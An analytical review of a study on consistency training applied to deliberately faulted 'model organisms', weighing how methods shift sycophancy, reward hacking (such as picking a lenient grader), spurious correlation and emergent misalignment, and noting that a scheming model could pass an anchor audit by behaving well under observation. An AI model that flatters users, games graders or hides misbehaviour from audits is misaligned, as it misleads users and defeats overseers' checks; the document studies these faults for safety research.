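Consistency training with BCT, ACT or OPCT assumes that the model behaves acceptably on the clean prompt. If a model already flatters its users or cheats at its tasks, its own answers are bad training targets. Confirmation bias in image classifiers is a small-scale example of this problem. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, looked for the same problem in language models with deliberately induced faults.

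Africa and Mani's *Consistency Non-Neutrality Hypothesis* is that consistency training generally changes how often a model misbehaves. They call a method ε-non-neutral if it changes the rate of a fault by more than ε in either direction. Few people would expect any fine-tuning to leave every fault unchanged, so the direction of the change is more interesting. Africa and Mani expect consistency training to weaken faults that vary with wording and sampling, and to strengthen consistent ones.

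### Four induced faults

A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it. The term comes from biology, and *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by Hubinger and colleagues, proposed its use for AI. Africa and Mani fine-tuned seven open-weight models, from Mistral 7B to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, to have one of four faults:

| Fault | Training data | Misbehaviour in the test | Average rate (%) |
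|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | About 20 greatest-common-divisor problems, with the model confirming correct user answers | Confirming a wrong answer | 77.6 |
| Reward hacking | About 1,000 examples of cheating on small tasks | Cheating on 24 tasks, for example by picking a lenient grader | 76.1 |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which praise goes with the word "ambiance" | Relying on that word when it misleads | 40.3 |
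| Emergent misalignment | 3,000 examples of risky financial advice | Answering open questions in ways a judge finds badly misaligned | 18.0 |

The five smaller models each had five training runs per fault and the two 70B models had one, which makes 108 organisms. Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods. Two were ACT and BCT. In the other five, the organism answers new prompts, the method turns those answers into labels, and ordinary fine-tuning trains the organism on them:

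- *Self-Confidence* samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability per token.
- *Diverse-Decoding* generates three answers in different ways and lets a separate ranking model choose.
- *Multi-View Consistency* keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format.
- *Self-Refinement* has the model revise its own draft.
- *Self-Rewarding* has the model score its answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in front of it.

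The results varied a lot between runs, so the main measure is *sign consistency*, the share of runs in which the fault became less common. A neutral method should score about 50%. A fall of 0.1 points counts the same as a fall of 60 points. A run with no change counts against the method, so a sign consistency of 25% doesn't mean the fault became more common in the other 75% of runs.

The significance tests also treat every run as independent, although runs on the same model are likely to give similar results. If twenty independent runs all showed a fall, the p-value would be about 0.000002. If the twenty runs came from four models, and runs on the same model always gave the same result, there would be only four independent results and the p-value would be 0.125.

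### ACT and BCT

ACT and BCT had the largest effects. Changes are in percentage points, and each figure comes from 20 runs on the smaller models:

| Fault | ACT: average change | ACT: runs with a fall (%) | BCT: average change | BCT: runs with a fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | 100 | −48.5 | 95 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | 95 | −17.5 | 95 |
| Spurious correlation | +9.5 | 30 | −13.2 | 70 |
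| Sycophancy | +18.8 | 10 | +10.0 | 35 |

The capability scores make these results hard to interpret. After BCT, the models averaged 25.7% on MMLU and 1.5% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. After ACT, they averaged 28.2% and 5.0%. After the five labelling methods, they averaged 52% to 53% on MMLU and 21% to 29% on GPQA. Guessing would score about 25% on either test, so most GPQA answers after BCT and ACT were probably unreadable or missing, as with gpt-oss-20b after BCT.

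Broken output would lower reward hacking, because a model that can't write usable text can't cheat at a task. It could also raise measured sycophancy, because the judge had to choose between "agreed" and "corrected" and might count a muddled answer that corrects nothing as agreement. I think broken output is a serious alternative to the explanation that ACT and BCT removed one fault and strengthened another.

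The paper gives no MMLU or GPQA scores from before consistency training, so it doesn't settle the question. Its tables also conflict. Mistral 7B averages 24.9% on MMLU with almost no variation across 100 labelling runs, yet every labelling method averages at least 52% across all models. A score that constant may indicate a problem with the evaluation. Africa and Mani conclude that ACT and BCT trade capability for safety, but in most of the experiments by Irpan and colleagues, neither method lowered MMLU scores much.

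The BCT loss may also have differed from the ordinary BCT that the main text describes. The appendix describes a loss that matches the model's next-token probabilities at the final tokens the two prompts share. This loss takes its anchor from the current weights at every step, so the anchor can drift. In the sycophancy example, the clean prompt ends with the two numbers and the wrapped prompt ends with "Is this right?", which leaves almost no shared text to train on.

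### The labelling methods

The five labelling methods had smaller effects. Each cell gives the average change in points on the smaller models, followed by the share of runs in which the fault became less common. In the first five rows, that share also includes the 70B runs. The last two rows are controls, run on four of the smaller models:

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
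|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | −2.8 / 41% | 0.0 / 50% | +2.2 / 33% | +4.2 / 15% |
| Diverse-Decoding | −27.7 / 74% | +0.2 / 43% | −3.9 / 64% | −1.7 / 42% |
| Multi-View Consistency | −2.0 / 41% | −1.4 / 76% | +2.5 / 37% | +4.2 / 22% |
| Self-Refinement | −11.6 / 74% | −5.3 / 78% | +0.1 / 52% | +7.8 / 22% |
| Self-Rewarding | −1.5 / 37% | −1.9 / 70% | −2.7 / 63% | +6.0 / 26% |
| Greedy self-training | −7.1 / 70% | −0.8 / 80% | +1.2 / 40% | −0.7 / 30% |
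| Choice by an outside reward model | −6.2 / 65% | −0.5 / 75% | +1.7 / 40% | +1.5 / 10% |

Among the five methods, only the Self-Confidence result for sycophancy remains significant after correction for the number of tests. About three quarters of the average fall in emergent misalignment came from borderline answers, which the judge scored between 20 and 40 out of 100. The fall was 6.7 points when Africa and Mani counted all answers scored below 40, but 1.6 points when they counted only those below 20.

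### When choosing the best answer makes a fault worse

Africa and Mani prove a result about methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the chance that an answer with score s shows a given fault, and suppose the method draws k answers independently. If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to show the fault as a random answer, and a larger k can't lower that chance. If η never rises with the score, both inequalities reverse.

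To see why, let F(t) be the chance that one answer scores t or less. The best of k answers scores t or less only if all k do, which has probability F(t)ᵏ. Picking the best answer therefore shifts the labels towards higher scores, and the new fault rate is the average of η over the scores of the selected answers.

Suppose a user asks a sycophantic model to confirm that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Half of the model's answers are confident and half are hesitant. The confident ones agree with the user 80% of the time and the hesitant ones 40%, so a random answer agrees 60% of the time. If the method keeps the most confident of three answers, it keeps a hesitant one only when all three are hesitant, which happens one time in eight. The chosen answer then agrees 7/8 × 80% + 1/8 × 40% = 75% of the time. If the two rates were swapped, so that the hesitant answers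 were more sycophantic, the chosen answer would agree 45% of the time. If both kinds agreed 60% of the time, the chosen answer would also agree 60% of the time.

A developer can estimate η before training by scoring a batch of answers and measuring how often the fault appears at each score. The fault rate among the chosen answers is an average of η, so selection can't change it by more than the difference between η's highest and lowest values. When Africa and Mani did this, most η curves varied by less than 10 percentage points. For reward hacking on the instruction-tuned 70B model with Diverse-Decoding, η ranged from 47% to 56%.

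Selection therefore seems too weak to explain the largest changes, although the proposition covers only the labels, and training could magnify a small difference in them. Results from varying k also suggest that selection is too weak. On Llama 3.1 8B with reward hacking, sampling just one answer (k = 1), which leaves nothing to select from, gave the largest fall for two of three methods and nearly the largest for the third.

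One curve, for the instruction-tuned 8B Llama, had a clearer slope, with high-scoring answers showing *less* reward hacking than low-scoring ones. Africa and Mani take this as a sign that selection would make reward hacking worse, but their own proposition implies that selection should reduce it. The labelling methods did reduce reward hacking on that model, by 14.9 points on average.

### Do stable faults get stronger?

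Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy rose while reward hacking fell because sycophancy is the more stable behaviour. They compared the labels that the 8B and 70B instruction-tuned Llamas produced for the same prompts, and the KL divergence was about ten times as high for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic answers followed a template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms.

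This evidence is indirect because it compares two models instead of one model under different wordings. The sycophancy prompts are also all arithmetic problems of one type, so even honest answers would look alike. A better test would measure how often the same model misbehaves across the prompt changes that training will use, then check whether that rate predicts the result of training.

Greedy self-training serves as a control. It fine-tunes the organism on its single most likely answer to each prompt, without scoring or choosing among answers. The organisms agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time on average, so this training should have made sycophancy worse if stability were enough to strengthen a fault, but the average change was −0.7 points. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment also fell under the control, so at least part of their fall doesn't require a consistency method.

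Africa and Mani conclude that training on the model's own answers weakens brittle faults and that scoring or selection strengthens sycophancy. The first claim fits the control results. The second has weaker support, because the two largest rises in sycophancy came from Self-Refinement and Self-Rewarding, which don't choose between answers. When Africa and Mani compared matching runs, only Multi-View Consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did, and that difference (p = 0.042) would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

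The effect of fine-tuning on a model's own answers can also vary by model. When Gupta and colleagues ran a similar control on ordinary instruction-tuned models, it reduced how often Gemma 2 2B followed the trained type of hint by two thirds as much as BCT did, but it made Llama 3.1 8B follow hints more often. A short round of fine-tuning on harmless instructions later made every model more likely to follow hints, including the original models, which had no consistency training.

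Africa and Mani's broader explanation is *distributional shift*, which they define as KL(labels || original model). They don't report the shift for each method, so nobody can yet check whether a larger shift goes with a larger effect. The shift would be zero if the labels were unaltered random samples from the original model on the same prompts, and training on them would at first have no effect on average. So something in the labelling, such as greedy decoding, revision or added scores, must change the distribution. Even the limit of 256 tokens per label could matter, because some of the reward-hacking tests count words.

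The 70B results are another problem for the stability account. Reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23.0 points on average, whereas it had usually fallen in the smaller models. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, which would make the cheating stable. But emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs, by 22.2 points, and one could have predicted a rise by the same argument. Without a measure of stability taken before training, the explanation can fit either result. The 70B results are also much less certain than the others because there was only one training run per model and fault.

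### Why did harmful compliance rise?

Africa and Mani also tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. The average score rose from 0.003 before consistency training to 0.113 afterwards, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the scoring formula:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

Refusal is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and the two quality ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An average of 0.113 could mean that a model gives harmful answers with the maximum score of 1 on 11% of requests, or weak answers scoring 0.25 on 45% of requests. Africa and Mani treat a higher score as safer in one passage of their appendix and describe the rise as a recovery, but by the formula it is a rise in harmful compliance.

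Further fine-tuning may have worn away some of the models' refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini produced threats and insults after fine-tuning on the Dolly instruction data, but not before. However, several of the organisms seem to come from base models, which have had little or no training to refuse, so refusals are unlikely to have kept their scores close to zero before the further fine-tuning.

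They may have been unable to write useful answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) presents the score as a measure of both willingness and capability, so a model that answers every request with fragments of arithmetic would score close to zero. Inducing sycophancy involved ten passes through about 20 arithmetic problems, which could well have produced such a model. If consistency training then restored some general ability, harmful answers would improve along with harmless ones. After training, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.103 and the instruction-tuned version 0.022, which fits this explanation.

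The size of the rise is also uncertain, because other appendix tables give average scores of 0.067 and 0.019 for the labelling methods after training. Scores for the original models, before anyone induced a fault, would show whether consistency training made the models more dangerous or partly undid the first round of fine-tuning. Reporting refusal separately from answer quality would help too.

### Reconciling the sycophancy results

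BCT and ACT usually reduced sycophancy in Irpan and colleagues' experiments but raised it on average in Africa and Mani's. The anchor may explain the difference. If training towards a frozen anchor worked perfectly, a fault would become as common on wrapped prompts as it had been on clean ones. Training would therefore reduce the fault on wrapped prompts if it was originally less common on clean prompts, and increase it if it was originally more common on them.

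Irpan and colleagues started with models that mostly behaved well on clean prompts, and they filtered unsafe answers out of the jailbreak anchors. They warned that consistency methods could otherwise "train the model to be consistently *unsafe*". Africa and Mani say that their model organisms were already sycophantic, so even the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic.

This explanation is plausible in general but doesn't fit the paper's own example well. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and includes no suggestion from the user, so the model has nothing to agree with. The paper doesn't report how often the clean answers showed the fault. Without that measurement, a drifting anchor or damaged output could explain the rise just as well.

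In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah used BCT against the triggers that inoculation prompting leaves behind. They found that a sound anchor can help even a model that researchers have made misaligned.

The labelling methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but the average change on the instruction-tuned version was −0.2 points. Across all five smaller models, the average rise was about 4 points. If these figures come from the same runs, the other three models rose by less than one point on average, and the base Llama model accounts for nearly all of the overall rise. There is therefore less reason to expect the same effect in a finished chat model, but the rise is a serious concern for developers who apply these methods before instruction tuning.

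### Auditing the anchor

Before training, a developer can check the anchor by sampling the model's answers to clean prompts and measuring how often each known fault appears, then doing the same for wrapped prompts. If 300 randomly chosen answers to clean prompts contain no faults, the true rate is probably below 1%. If faults appear, the developer can filter out the faulty answers or first repair the model's behaviour on clean prompts. Africa and Mani similarly recommend dealing with sycophancy before consistency training and attacking the model again afterwards. A greedy self-training run would show how much of any change comes from fine-tuning alone.

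The audit has to cover more than the fault the developer wants to remove, because the anchor also carries over everything else in the model's answers. It also needs a judge that can recognise each fault. A judge can easily catch a model organism that openly confirms wrong arithmetic, but a *scheming* model, which behaves well under observation while pursuing a hidden goal, could pass the audit by giving faultless answers.

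Africa and Mani did not test scheming or deception, though they expect it to be a coherent fault, which by their account means consistency training could strengthen it. They gave their model organisms faults by fine-tuning them on narrow data, and excluded runs in which this failed. Faults that arise during a developer's normal training may be more or less stable than these. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* acknowledges that the least realistic organisms show only that a behaviour is possible. The research agenda of UK AISI, Africa and Mani's institute, still lists as an open question whether consistency training can remove misalignment from a model built to resist it.
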